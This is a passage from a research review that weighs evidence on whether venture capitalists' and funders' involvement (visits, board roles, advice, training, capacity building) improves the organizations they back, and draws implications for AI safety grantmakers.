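The evidence that pitches increased has a weakness, though, because Fu detected pitches from start-up employees' phones near the investor's office. Anything that made that office easier to reach could have increased visits, strangers' trips and apparent pitches together. The share of unicorns among the start-ups that pitched has the same weakness, because Fu used the phone data to identify those start-ups. The founders' ratings and the results of the investor's own new investments come from other sources, so they avoid this problem. *Human Capital in Venture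 Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) also found that reputation attracts good companies. Venture capitalists who only just made it onto the Forbes Midas List, a ranking of top investors, gained better access to highly valued start-ups, although their reputation came from fame rather than from helping founders.

If Fu is right, involvement can improve an investor's record without improving any company. An investor known to be helpful attracts better applicants, picks from among them and does well. Much of what looks like a treatment effect would then be a selection effect that the investor earned by being helpful. Attracting better applicants may also do little for start-ups as a whole, since some of those applicants would otherwise have gone to another investor.

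In an appendix, Fu also estimates that a 10% increase in meetings, on the same generous definition, directly raises the visited company's chance of becoming a unicorn by 0.39 percentage points. This estimate is much less reliable than the main results. Each company either becomes a unicorn or doesn't, so Fu couldn't compare the same pair across months. The analysis controls only for the investor and the month, not for distance or city. People travel more between nearby offices, and a start-up near its investors may be more likely to succeed anyway because it is in a place like San Francisco.

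Fu uses this estimate in a rough calculation, which suggests that investors gain about as much from the better deals that visits attract as from improving the companies they visit. Fu also assumes that the gains from improving companies mostly arise in the first six months after an investment, so the calculation is only weak evidence that the two gains are similar.

### Why simple comparisons make involvement look harmful

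Investors visit struggling companies more than successful ones. In Fu's data, companies that never became unicorns received about twice as many visits as those that did. Over 70% of visits went to companies that eventually lost value, and less than 5% went to those whose value rose more than tenfold. A simple comparison of visits with results would therefore make visits look bad for companies.

Fu considers whether involvement harms companies, but rejects this because founders give better ratings to investors who visit more, and because Bernstein and colleagues found that involvement helps. More likely, companies in trouble need more help. Age could also explain some of the difference, because early-stage companies receive more visits and have longer to go before they can succeed.

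The same problem affects research on steering. Replacing a company's founder is one of the most drastic things an investor can do. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx found that start-ups that did this performed worse than others in simple comparisons. They then used changes that 14 US states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict executives from leaving to work for a rival. The changes affected how many outside executives a start-up could hire. In this natural experiment, replacing the founder improved performance. Investors had probably been replacing founders mostly at companies that were already doing badly.

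So in venture capital, a simple comparison is likely to understate the benefits of involvement.

### Remote investing during the pandemic

Within countries, venture capital firms invested farther from home when travel was restricted in 2020. If contact in person matters so much, they should have stayed closer. Han, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Death of Distance?*, studied 4,086 venture capital firms in 49 countries. Compared with 2017, the same firms invested in companies 11.4% farther away in 2020 and 29.7% farther away in 2021. The published version, *Invest Local or Remote?*, reports that the change continued after economies reopened.

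However, investors didn't treat video calls as equal to meetings. The move to distant companies was stronger for smaller deals and in industries where outsiders can judge a company more easily. Alekseeva, Dalla Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *From In-Person To Online*, also found that investors backed more distant start-ups, but changed their selection criteria and how they teamed up with other investors. They conclude that online contact can't perfectly replace meeting in person. *The Staying Power of Face-to-face in the Global Venture Capital Market* reports that foreign investment in a country fell after it halted inbound travel, mainly because foreign investors knew less about the companies than the founders did.

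There is less evidence on how the companies fared. In an earlier poster, Alekseeva and colleagues reported that start-ups that investors had found online were no less likely to raise a second round or exit early. But investors who couldn't visit may have compensated by choosing safer companies. Early exits are also a poor measure of companies that need a decade to succeed.

These studies are mostly about choosing companies, when an investor must decide whether to trust a founder. Advising a founder the investor already knows may work better over video than choosing one does. Fu found that visits had a larger effect on investors' later success in the two years before the pandemic than over the whole period, and suggests this is because meeting in person works better than meeting online. But the estimates are imprecise, and phone location data don't measure how much advice investors gave online.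 The airline data end in 2006, before video calls were common in business, so a shorter flight might make less difference today.

### What the studies establish together

These natural experiments are good evidence that venture capitalists do more than pick winners. The airline study is the strongest of them, because it examines changes in investors' involvement after they had already chosen their companies. Still, estimates that compare involvement with selection tend to find that selection matters more.

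Of the three kinds of involvement, connecting has the most support, mainly from evidence that companies have trouble raising money after a director dies. This fits the theoretical prediction that introductions have the fewest drawbacks. The study of founder replacement suggests that steering can also help, at least when investors have the power and the motive to remove a failing manager. None of the studies isolates the effect of mentoring.

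Some of the benefits of making connections may also come at other companies' expense. If a well-known director persuades an investor to fund one start-up, that investor has less money for others. A study comparing the start-up with its rivals will show an improvement even if total innovation does not change. An introduction is more valuable overall when it brings in new money or matches people and projects better.

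Patents and exits are also imperfect measures of research quality. An investor can increase patents by telling a company to file for inventions it already has, without improving its research. The rise in citations per patent makes it less likely that this explains the whole increase, but citations measure influence on later patents, not benefit to the public. Exits are an even weaker measure of research quality, because an investor can help sell a company by knowing the right buyer. Many useful results in AI safety would never lead to a patent or an exit.

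The airline, director-death and phone studies covered only American companies that had already attracted venture capital. Most of their investors were involved to some extent from the start, so the studies measure the effect of somewhat easier visits or a different director, not of moving from no involvement to some. A funder who has never spoken to its grantees can't use these studies to estimate what a first conversation would achieve.

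The investors also owned part of each company, which gave them a financial reason to offer good advice and to stop when it wasn't helping. Grantmakers usually lack this motive, so their involvement may not have the same effect.

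## How much of investors' success is selection, and what attention costs

The studies of airline routes and directors' deaths don't show how much of an investor's success comes from helping companies and how much comes from starting with better ones. Investors need to know this to decide how to divide their time between advising companies and evaluating others.

### Sorting and influence

Companies with more experienced investors are more likely to go public. *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen, 2007) splits this difference into influence (the effect of having an experienced investor) and sorting (the selection effect of experienced investors getting better companies).

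Experienced investors may be better judges of companies, but founders also choose between investors. As Schrimpf (2021) explains in *Matching*, lecture slides that cover Sørensen's model, founders care about who the investor is as well as the financial offer. The strongest companies can therefore pick the most experienced investors, leaving weaker companies with the others.

Investors judge companies partly on things that no database records, such as how well a founder answers difficult questions, so comparing companies of the same size and industry doesn't remove the effect of sorting. Sørensen instead used information about the rest of the market. An investor's rivals affect which companies the investor gets, but their experience shouldn't affect how those companies do afterwards.

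For example, imagine that Denver and Boston each have two investors, one strong company and one weak company:

| City | Investor's past deals | Company | Chance of going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 50 | Strong | 30% |
| Denver | 10 | Weak | 14% |
| Boston | 100 | Strong | 36% |
| Boston | 50 | Weak | 18% |

The investors with 50 past deals are equally experienced, so the 12-point gap between their companies (30% against 18%) comes from sorting. The two strong companies are equally good, so the 6-point gap between them (36% against 30%) comes from influence. Together, the two effects explain the whole 18-point gap between Boston's two investors. Sørensen's actual estimates were similar. Both effects were significant, and sorting mattered almost twice as much as influence for differences in how often companies went public.

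Real companies don't come labeled as strong or weak, so the model has to infer their quality. In simplified notation, it has two equations:

value of a match = α × (observed traits) + η

score for going public = β × (observed traits) + ε

A company goes public if its score is above zero. The observed traits include the investor's experience, while η and ε stand for everything missing from the data. Sørensen assumes the matches are stable, meaning no investor and company would both prefer each other to their current partners. If an experienced investor backed an unimpressive company when better-looking ones would have accepted, the company probably had hidden strengths, and so a high η. If companies with a high η also go public unusually often, the model attributes that part of their success to sorting, and the effect of experience that remains in β to influence.

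This method works only if rivals affect nothing except who gets which company. It fails if a booming market attracts experienced investors and also makes it easier for every company to go public. The model also assumes that each company has one investor, although many have several. It assumes that every investor takes the same fixed share of a company's value, so a founder can't attract a better investor by offering a larger stake.

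Finally, η and ε have to follow a normal distribution. Assumptions like this supply some of the information that the data can't. Fox, Hsu and Yang's *Unobserved Heterogeneity in Matching Games with an Application to Venture Capital* shows that researchers can't fully infer the hidden traits of each match from data on who matched with whom unless they also have information on those who found no partner.

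Sørensen's study covered only venture capitalists, so it doesn't compare hands-on funders with hands-off ones. Influence also includes whatever a company gains from a well-known investor's name, which takes up none of the investor's time.

### Models that give investors more credit

*Synergizing Ventures* (Akcigit, Dinlersoz and colleagues, 2019) seems to find the opposite. In its model of the American economy, founders get money either from banks, which offer little expertise, or from venture capitalists, who also advise them. The researchers fitted the model to data on American companies from 1980 to 2012, then changed how it matched start-ups with investors.

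| Scenario | Economic growth per year |
|---|---|
| Venture capital as in the data | 1.80% |
| Every start-up gets bank finance | 1.30% |
| Venture capitalists match with start-ups at random | 1.78% |
| Venture capitalists back only the most promising tenth of start-ups | 1.96% |

The 28% drop, from 1.80% to 1.30%, comes from a scenario in which Akcigit and colleagues removed every difference between the effects of venture capital and bank finance. In their model, venture capital brings larger research budgets as well as expertise, so the drop isn't the effect of advice alone. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago nevertheless describes it as what would happen if venture capitalists provided only money and no expertise.

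Random matching lowers growth by only about 1% in the model, but this probably understates the importance of selection, because a start-up counts as promising only if it was among the largest tenth by number of employees when it got its funding. Any other advantage that venture capitalists spotted, such as a better product or a more ambitious founder, is counted as something they added. Among start-ups outside the largest tenth, 24% of those with venture capital were in the top tenth ten years later, against 1.7% of those without. Advice and money are unlikely to explain all of that gap, because most of the start-ups without venture capital were ordinary businesses with little prospect of growing fast.

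Akcigit and colleagues also compared start-ups that had venture capital with others of similar size and the same age, industry and state. Over ten years, average employment grew by about 475% in those with venture capital and 230% in the others. They conclude that venture capitalists account for up to nearly half of the growth. The true share is probably lower, because this comparison can't remove hidden differences between the two groups. Start-ups with highly experienced investors also ended up with about 32% more employees than those with less experienced ones, after adjusting for the size of the first investment. This suggests that investors contribute more than money, although some of this gap probably reflects sorting too.

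An investor's help also has drawbacks. *Venture Capital Contracts* (Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg, 2019) uses first-round deals from 2002 to 2015 to estimate how contract terms affect companies. In the paper's model, founders and investors meet by chance, then either make a deal or keep looking. Similar founders therefore end up with different investors and terms, which helps separate the effect of a contract from the effect of the quality of the people who sign it.

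They estimate that the average company is worth most when the investor owns 15% of the shares, but the average investor owned 40%. Suppose a company would be worth $10 million under the contract that maximizes its value. The investor's part would be worth $2.8 million, because special payout terms make 15% of the shares worth about 28% of the company. Under the average contract, the company would be worth only $8.3 million, but the investor would gain because their part would be nearly half of that, or about $4 million.

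Giving investors board seats also lowered the average start-up's chance of success, although it could raise it when the investor was very good. The researchers can't identify the reason from their model, but they suggest that founders may work less hard when they have less control, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts. For a founder at the 99th percentile of quality, moving from the worst investor they could match with to the best still raised the company's value by 89% and the value of the founder's stake by 33%.

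These models' estimates of investors' value differ partly because the comparisons differ. Sørensen compares experienced venture capitalists with less experienced ones, while Akcigit and colleagues compare venture capitalists with banks, a much larger difference in involvement. Hidden quality can be treated as sorting in Sørensen's model, but most of it counts as the investor's contribution in the model by Akcigit and colleagues.

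If experienced investors demand contract terms that reduce a company's value, Sørensen's estimate of their influence may also understate the benefit of their help, because it combines that benefit with the harm from the terms. Sørensen's model is still the better guide to the importance of selection, because it allows for qualities that only investors can see. But its ratio of almost two to one comes from one market and one measure of success, and it could be quite different for research grants.

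### How investors rank their own work

Venture capitalists tend to rank choosing companies above helping them. In *Venture Capitalists and COVID-19* (2020), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues summarize a survey they ran in late 2015 and early 2016, which received 885 responses. For each deal they closed, investors reviewed more than 100 opportunities, spent an average of 118 hours investigating the deal and called ten references. They tended to be active in their companies afterwards, but many said that finding and choosing deals mattered most to their success.

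*How Does VC Specialization Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 27% of the investors surveyed ranked their own services as the most important source of value. Ewens and colleagues report that 33% of investors called the board an important factor in failed investments, slightly more than the share who said it contributed to successful ones.

In mid-2020, Gompers and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 venture capitalists, who said the pandemic had hurt 48% of their companies, including 10% severely. Even so, they had hardly changed how they split their time between helping companies and looking for new ones.

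These answers are opinions, and investors may overrate their own judgment. In the 2020 survey, 91% expected to beat the public stock markets. *Busy Venture Capitalists and Investment Performance* (Abuzov, 2024) cites research by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf that found almost no correlation between experienced investors' initial assessments of start-ups and how those start-ups later performed. Sorting could be large even if investors were poor judges, because good founders may seek out experienced investors.

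### What distraction costs

Abuzov's own study examines what happens when investors have less time to choose. When a company goes public, the venture capitalists on its board help choose banks, set the share price and deal with investors, which takes about three months. Abuzov compared start-ups that individual partners backed while another of their companies was going public with start-ups that other investors backed in the same industry, state and quarter. The analysis also controls for fixed differences between partners, so a partner who always chooses badly can't explain the result.

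The start-ups with busy investors were 9.3% less likely to go public or find a buyer. Their exit multiples, which measure what investors got back for each dollar they put in, were 18.8% lower. When the partner had already taken a company public, start-ups were only 7% less likely to exit successfully, compared with 15% less likely when the partner hadn't.

Other patterns suggest that distraction was the cause. The effect appeared only around the active phase of the public offering. It was much weaker, and not significant, when the partner was busy selling a company, which usually takes less work. There was no effect on follow-on investments in companies the investors already knew, or on deals that another investor led.

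Busy partners may also have given their new companies less help at the start, but this probably isn't the main explanation, because they took part in these companies' later funding rounds and tried to turn them around. Some good founders may have turned down a partner who seemed too busy, which would be another harm caused by distraction.

A public offering demands an unusual amount of attention from an investor, so a monthly call with a grantee is unlikely to do as much damage. Still, the study is good evidence that work for existing companies can lead to worse choices of new ones. A funder deciding whether to offer more advice should consider that doing so could worsen its choice of new grantees.

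Funders can't use Sørensen's ratio to decide how to divide their week, though. Selection could explain most of an investor's success even if the next hour would be better spent helping founders. For example, a tenth reference call may rarely change a decision, while a first conversation with a struggling founder might prevent a serious mistake.

### When light involvement works better

Some investors have deliberately become less involved. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) documents a rise in "spray and pray" investing, in which investors give a little money and limited governance to many start-ups and are more willing to abandon them. The practice spread after new technology made certain businesses cheaper to start, and it relies on first experiments that reveal a lot about whether a venture will succeed.

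For example, suppose that 10% of ideas are good and a funder has $1 million for early tests. If each test costs $50,000, the funder can test 20 ideas, of which two are good on average. If good ideas pass 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, 1.8 good ideas and 1.8 bad ones will pass on average. Half of the ideas that pass are good, compared with 10% of those tested, and the funder hasn't had to advise anyone.

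Now suppose a test costs $250,000, and good ideas pass 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. The funder can test only four ideas, and about 14% of those that pass will be good, which is barely better than choosing at random. This funder has more reason to choose carefully before testing and to help the projects it picks.

Spray and pray also changed which technologies investors backed. Innovation increased disproportionately where early tests were quick and cheap, while complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less, became a smaller share of the total. Similarly, a hands-off funder that renews grants only for projects that show results within six months will tend to lose projects that need longer.

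Close involvement can create the same bias. Li and colleagues studied about 90,000 quarterly observations of drug projects at biotech start-ups. Investors with smaller, more concentrated portfolios were more likely to sit on their companies' boards, but those companies' drugs moved through trials more slowly. When a company's investors had portfolios one standard deviation larger, its projects were 0.45 percentage points more likely to advance in a given quarter, an increase equal to about a third of the average rate.

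The biotech companies that went public had started more than 12 projects on average, far more than they could afford to take through trials. Li and colleagues argue that active investors make companies shelve too many early projects, because the investors may need to sell their shares before the value of slow research becomes clear. Companies with concentrated investors more often cited "pipeline priority" as the reason for ending a project, but they weren't more likely to cite a lack of funding. The slowdown was significant only for early-phase projects and for diseases where research takes longest.

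Investors with larger portfolios might simply have backed better companies. To test this, Li and colleagues looked at what happened after state pension funds adopted environmental and sustainable investment principles, a change that led some concentrated investors to widen their portfolios. Drug projects at companies these investors already backed then advanced faster. This makes selection a less likely explanation, but the new principles may have changed the investors' behavior in other ways.

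Focusing on the best drug delays the others, so slower progress by the average project isn't necessarily bad. However, companies with concentrated investors were also less likely to go public, so there is little sign that the extra focus helped.

Li and colleagues also repeated the airline-route test with their own data. Greater involvement by lead investors seemed to slow projects in early trials and speed up those in late trials, when companies were mostly preparing to sell a product. But Bernstein and colleagues found the largest gains in patents at early-stage companies. Both findings could be right, since a company can file more patents on its main discovery while exploring fewer new ones.

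*Size and Focus of a Venture Capitalist's Portfolio* shows, in theory, that a small portfolio lets an investor give each start-up more help, which also encourages founders to work harder. A large portfolio of similar companies lets the investor move help from a start-up that fails to one that can still use it. Under this theory, a small portfolio is better when each start-up could pay off enough to justify the extra attention.

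Light involvement therefore makes most sense when early tests are cheap and informative, or when a funder has many good applicants and little time to judge them. It can also suit exploratory research that takes longer to show results than an active funder would like to wait. But the funder then has to keep paying despite some disappointing results, which spray-and-pray investors don't do. Closer involvement is easier to justify when tests are so expensive that a funder can back only a few projects, or when researchers have settled on a method and mainly need help applying it.

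## Trials of advice, mentoring and training

None of the venture capital studies isolates the effect of advice. Trials can come closer, because researchers can offer advice or training to only some organizations, or assign different advisers to different organizations. Most of these trials involved start-ups, but one large trial involved nonprofits. It is probably the closest thing to a test of what hands-on AI safety funders do.

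### Why the choice of adviser matters

*When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at a three-day retreat for technology founders, held in Mysore in January 2016 by iSPIRT, an Indian software industry group. The researchers randomly paired 100 of the founders, whose companies were about three years old and had 12.6 employees on average. For two days the members of each pair advised each other on managing people, finding opportunities to grow and competing with rivals. They left with a checklist of changes to make over the next year.

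Before the retreat, the founders reported how often they set shared goals with their teams, measured employees' performance, gave feedback and set clear expectations for projects. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how actively each founder managed people.

The researchers interviewed 90 of the founders by phone after ten months and checked on all 100 companies after two years through their websites and LinkedIn profiles. Founders whose partners scored one standard deviation higher on the index, roughly the difference between doing these things monthly and weekly, had companies about 28% larger, or 2.5 extra employees for the median company. Their companies also had an 85% chance of still being in business after two years, compared with 75% for founders with the less active partners.

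The partner's habits seem to have mattered more than their credentials. The result barely changed when Chatterji and colleagues controlled for whether the partner had a business degree, had raised money from investors or ran a larger company. A partner's business degree had no detectable effect on growth. After ten months, founders with more active partners used more words about managing people when they described what they had changed.

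The partner's management style made almost no difference to growth among the 23 founders who had an MBA. The 40 companies that had been through an incubator or accelerator also seemed less affected, but this result was significant in only one of two analyses of growth, and not for survival. These founders may already have known what an active partner could teach them, or their training may have made them more skeptical of advice in general, which would also have protected them from bad advice.

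The experiment had no group without an adviser, so it shows that one adviser can be much better than another, but not that having an adviser is better than having none. Chatterji and colleagues argue that passive partners did harm, because companies whose founders had a passive partner shrank to an estimated four employees after two years. But some of those companies would probably have shrunk anyway.

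The effect is also surprisingly large for two days of conversation. Some pairs may have kept in touch, and the effect was about twice as large for the ten pairs who lived in the same city. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect, since there were only 50 pairs. Even if the true effect is half as big, a funder can't assume that its advice will do no harm. A grantmaker who advises ten organizations on management could spread good habits or poor ones to all ten.

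### Money with and without schooling

Good advice might still make little difference if a young organization mainly needs money. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied this question using Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator. An accelerator supports a group of start-ups for a fixed period, usually with money, office space and training. Start-Up Chile gives each participant about $40,000 and a shared office for six months, and takes no shares.

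About 100 start-ups join each cohort, and about 20 of them also win a place in what the researchers call the entrepreneurship school. Start-ups in the school have monthly 30-minute meetings with program staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set their own milestones and account for their progress. They also represent the program at public events and meet its guests, who have included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The program advertises these start-ups on its website.

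The researchers had data on 3,258 applicants from seven cohorts, of whom 616 took part. They measured the effect of the money and office space by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for admission. They measured the effect of adding the school by making a similar comparison among 276 start-ups that had competed for a place in it, of which 59 got in. The school's cutoff was informal, so scoring above it made a place more likely but didn't guarantee one, and the method allows for this.

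Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that money and office space alone helped start-ups to raise more money, hire more people or survive. Over the next 4.75 years, adding the school raised average new capital from about $37,000 to $112,000 and the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8.

The school combined mentoring, connecting and publicity, so this result is weaker support for involvement than it looks. Investors may have treated a place in the school as a sign of quality, in which case a certificate might have worked as well as the meetings. The advisers were unpaid and held no shares. According to Casamatta's theory, advisers need a financial stake to make an effort, so either a stake matters less than the theory suggests or much of the benefit came from something other than advice.

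The two comparisons also involve different kinds of start-up. The result for money applies to applicants who barely got into the program, while the result for the school applies to participants who did fairly well in a later competition. Money might have helped the stronger group more. The study also doesn't show that grants are unimportant to research nonprofits, most of which can't open without one. Leatherbee, one of the researchers, sat on the program's advisory board during the study.

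### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Chatterji's founders mostly discussed how to run an existing company. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues taught founders how to decide whether their idea was worth pursuing, which is closer to the choices a research organization faces. Their 2024 paper, *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined four randomized trials with 759 firms in total. They ran the first in Milan in 2016 with 116 firms and repeated it in Milan (250 firms), Turin (132) and London (261). Most participants in the Italian trials were at an early stage, while the London trial also included more established small firms.

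Every firm received free training. Both groups had the same number of sessions, the same instructors and the same tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and a one-page summary of the business. Firms in the control group could use these tools however they liked. Instructors taught the other group to write down a theory of why their idea should work, derive predictions from it, test those predictions and change their minds if the results were bad. The trials compare two kinds of training, so like the retreat in Mysore, they can't show whether training is better than none.

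One London founder who sold consumer electronics believed that customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. After the training, the founder tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of the business.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months (nine months in London). They also scored how scientifically each founder made decisions, on a scale from 0 to 5. The special training raised this score by an average of 0.32 points, so it changed the founders' habits only slightly.

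| Outcome | Effect of the special training | Average or share for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the project | +9.8 percentage points | 34% |
| Made exactly one radical change to the business | +8.3 percentage points | 24% |
| Made more than two radical changes | −3.7 percentage points | 6% |
| Total revenue during the study | +€6,999 | €15,754 |

Founders with the special training also gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. The finding that they abandoned more projects is the most reliable, because the effect was similar in the three later trials (10 to 16 percentage points). In the first trial it was only 3.5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

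In the first trial, Camuffo and colleagues also found that the training led founders to make more radical changes, meaning changes to what they offered or to whom they sold it. That result didn't hold up in the combined data, where both groups made about the same number of changes on average. Founders with the special training were more likely to make one change and less likely to make many. The researchers interpret this as a more focused search for a good idea, but they developed the explanation after seeing the results, so it needs another test.

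The gain in revenue is uncertain. Most firms earned little or nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successful firms could account for much of the difference. The estimated effect on revenue was positive in all four trials, but Turin was the only one where it was statistically significant on its own.

### When giving up is a good result

Camuffo and colleagues regard it as a benefit when advice makes founders more likely to abandon their projects, because a founder who drops a bad idea can spend the remaining time and money on something better. Many funders would be disappointed if their advice had this effect on grantees.

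Suppose one research idea in five is good and a team has enough money for two years. If the team needs both years to find out whether an idea works, it has a 20% chance of finding a good one. If a well-designed test takes only six months, the team can try up to four ideas, and its chance of finding at least one good one rises to 59%. It will probably abandon several projects, and a funder that counted those as failures would think the team was doing badly.

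Accelerators may work partly in this way. Winston Smith and Anker (2025), in *The Paradox of Plenty*, summarize earlier research, including studies by Hallen and colleagues and by Yu, as showing that accelerators lead start-ups to be acquired sooner or to quit sooner. Yu's explanation, as Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee describe it, is that accelerators reveal sooner whether a start-up has potential. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also point out that researchers have had difficulty separating the effect of an accelerator's services from the effect of its choice of start-ups. An accelerator that chose risky start-ups would see more of them succeed quickly and more of them fail quickly, even if its mentoring had no effect.

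More closures can also be harmful. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training has two opposing effects. It helps founders find better ideas, which gives them less reason to quit, but it also makes them demand stronger evidence before they commit to one. The second effect seems to have been larger. Nobody knows how the abandoned projects would have turned out, so some founders may have become too doubtful and dropped good ideas. The revenue results suggest that this didn't hurt them on average, but a study of up to 16 months can't detect the loss of an idea that needed five years to succeed. This risk is greater in research, where early tests are often less informative than a week of sales.

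Survival is hard to interpret without knowing why organizations closed. Chatterji and colleagues counted staying open as a success, while Camuffo and colleagues counted it as a success when founders gave up. Both could be right, because a company with a good product can close if it is badly managed, and founders can also be right to end a project that has no future.

### The trial with nonprofits

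The US government's Compassion Capital Fund paid larger organizations to provide capacity building to small nonprofits that served poor communities. Capacity building means improving how an organization runs, for example its planning, fundraising, finances or board. *Improving Capacity among Nonprofits* (Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues, 2010) evaluated ten of these larger organizations. Each had to recruit about twice as many suitable nonprofits as it could help. The researchers then randomly assigned 237 nonprofits to receive help and 217 to go without it for 15 months. In the abstract of a later journal article, *The impact of capacity-building programs on nonprofits*, Minzner, Klerman and colleagues (2014) describe the trial as the first evaluation of nonprofit capacity building to use random assignment.

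The nonprofits mostly offered social services such as youth programs, education and help with housing. They were 16 years old on average, but a quarter had revenue of less than $25,000 a year and 40% had an unpaid director.

The help combined advice, training and money. An intermediary first assessed what a nonprofit needed, and usually gave it one regular contact who acted as a coach. Nonprofits assigned to receive help had an average of 43 hours of individual advice and 66 hours of group training, compared with 15 and 22 hours for the control group, which could look for help elsewhere. About 78% of the nonprofits assigned to receive help got a grant from their intermediary, compared with 9% of the control group. These grants averaged $10,712, roughly a tenth of a typical budget, and nonprofits had to spend them on improving the organization instead of on services.

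The trial tested a realistic amount of advice. The 43 hours come to about 40 minutes a week, and by the generous estimate based on Hazell's account, an AI safety grantmaker with ten grantees could give each about 80 minutes a week.

After 15 months the researchers surveyed the nonprofits again and compared the changes in the two groups. These are some of the results:

| Measure | With help, before and after | Control group, before and after | Significant effect? |
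|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in an assessment of its strengths and needs in the past year | 44%, 86% | 41%, 59% | Yes |
| Had a written strategic plan | 43%, 64% | 45%, 53% | Yes |
| Applied for or received any grant in the past year | 53%, 75% | 59%, 60% | Yes |
| Got money from a new source in the past year | 38%, 52% | 39%, 35% | Yes |
| Average grants from state and local government in the past year | $50,121, $9,743 | $34,595, $33,010 | Yes, in favor of the control group |
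| Clients served in the latest month | 413, 383 | 300, 387 | No |

The program clearly had some effect. Minzner and colleagues grouped their questions into five areas: organizational development, programs, revenue, leadership and community engagement. They tested each area's questions together, which guards against picking out lucky results, and the nonprofits that received help improved significantly more than the others in all five. Of the 120 outcomes they measured, 30 differed significantly between the two groups, when chance alone would produce about six.

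However, many of these outcomes measure the help itself. Intermediaries began by assessing each nonprofit's needs, so nonprofits that received help were naturally more likely to have taken part in an assessment. Minzner and colleagues list ten outcomes with relatively large effects. One is this assessment, and five count training that staff, directors or board members attended. Another is whether the nonprofit had enough computers, which many nonprofits bought with their grants.

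The other three concern fundraising. Nonprofits that received help sent more applications to the federal government, kept more sources of funding and were more likely to receive federal money for the first time. Some may have counted the program's own grant, which came from federal money, as one of those sources and as their first federal money. They also sent more applications to foundations, but the researchers found no significant sign that more of their applications succeeded or that they raised more grant money overall. Their grants from state and local government fell sharply compared with the control group's, which the researchers hadn't expected.

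The survey also asked nonprofits how far they had got with various improvements, from knowing they should work on something to being satisfied with it. The share that had at least made plans to evaluate their work better rose from 46% to 73% among those with help, and hardly changed in the control group. The share that had taken steps rose from 20% to 46% among those with help, and from 20% to 28% in the control group. This is encouraging, but an organization can learn what a good plan looks like without getting better at its work.

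The trial provides almost no evidence about services. The researchers asked how many people or families each nonprofit had served in its latest full month, and estimated that the program reduced this number by 69. The estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 250 to a rise of about 115. They didn't measure whether services improved or whether clients were better off, as they acknowledge. Nearly all the other data in the study are organizations' reports of their own capacity. In AI safety, the equivalent would be a trial that counted strategic plans and fundraising workshops but did not assess the research.

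Nonprofits that had received help may have described themselves generously, either out of gratitude or because they had learned what a well-run organization should do. The researchers promised not to show the answers to the intermediaries, but that wouldn't remove the temptation entirely. Also, 87% of the nonprofits assigned to receive help completed the full follow-up survey, compared with 63% of the control group. The researchers gave every answer within a group the same weight, which can't correct for differences between nonprofits that replied and those that didn't. The true benefit of the program was larger than it appears if the missing control nonprofits were doing worse than those that replied, and smaller if they were doing better.

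The researchers found little sign that the help affected whether nonprofits survived. They confirmed that eight nonprofits with help and nine in the control group had closed, but they couldn't establish what had happened to another 40. Fifteen months may also have been too short for better planning to improve services, or for the early gains to fade.

The effects were similar for old and new nonprofits, and for religious and secular ones. Whether the intermediary had run the program before made no detectable difference. This suggests that experience of giving this kind of help doesn't make an adviser much better at it, but the evidence is weak because there were few intermediaries.

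Capacity building also takes up a nonprofit's staff time and its leaders' attention, even when a funder pays for it, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review. In this trial, the additional advice and training took about 72 hours of staff time per organization, or roughly nine working days. That is a modest amount of time if the organization becomes better at its work, but the trial doesn't show that it did.

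A later study tracked finances for longer but did not use random assignment. According to NC State University, researchers examined proposals that more than 400 nonprofits had sent to one foundation over 12 years, and followed each nonprofit's finances for three years after the foundation's decision. In *Groundbreaking study shows positive impact of Meyer's capacity-building grants*, Myers (2017) announced on the foundation's behalf that the grants had helped nonprofits grow financially. But the foundation chose which applicants to fund, so part of the growth could be a selection effect.

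### Advisers who also control the money

The four sets of results are hard to combine, because each one tests different help against a different alternative.

| Study | Advisers | Main subject | Amount | Compared with | Advisers' control over money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Other founders | Managing people | Two days | An adviser with different habits | None |
| Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee | Staff, other founders and unpaid experts | Progress toward the founder's own goals | 30-minute monthly meetings, plus events | Money and office space alone | Little: the program paid a fixed grant, half of it after three months if the start-up survived |
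| Camuffo and colleagues | Experienced instructors | Testing business ideas | A course with individual feedback | The same course without the scientific method | None |
| Minzner and colleagues | Intermediaries' staff and consultants | Fundraising, planning and boards | 43 hours of advice, plus training | Less help and usually no grant | Some: intermediaries also made grants |

In the start-up trials, founders could ignore advice without losing money, and those with MBAs may have ignored it. Grantees are more likely to follow a funder's advice, which could make good advice more useful and bad advice more harmful. The results from Mysore suggest that the difference between good and bad advisers can be large.

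A funder's power could also weaken the most reliable benefit in these trials, that trained founders abandon more ideas. The founders in Camuffo's trials could tell their instructors that an idea had failed without risking any income. A researcher who tells a funder the same thing may lose the next grant, and so has a reason to continue with the failed idea. A funder could reduce this problem by promising to keep supporting the team if it changes projects, much as Manso's theory recommends tolerating early failure.

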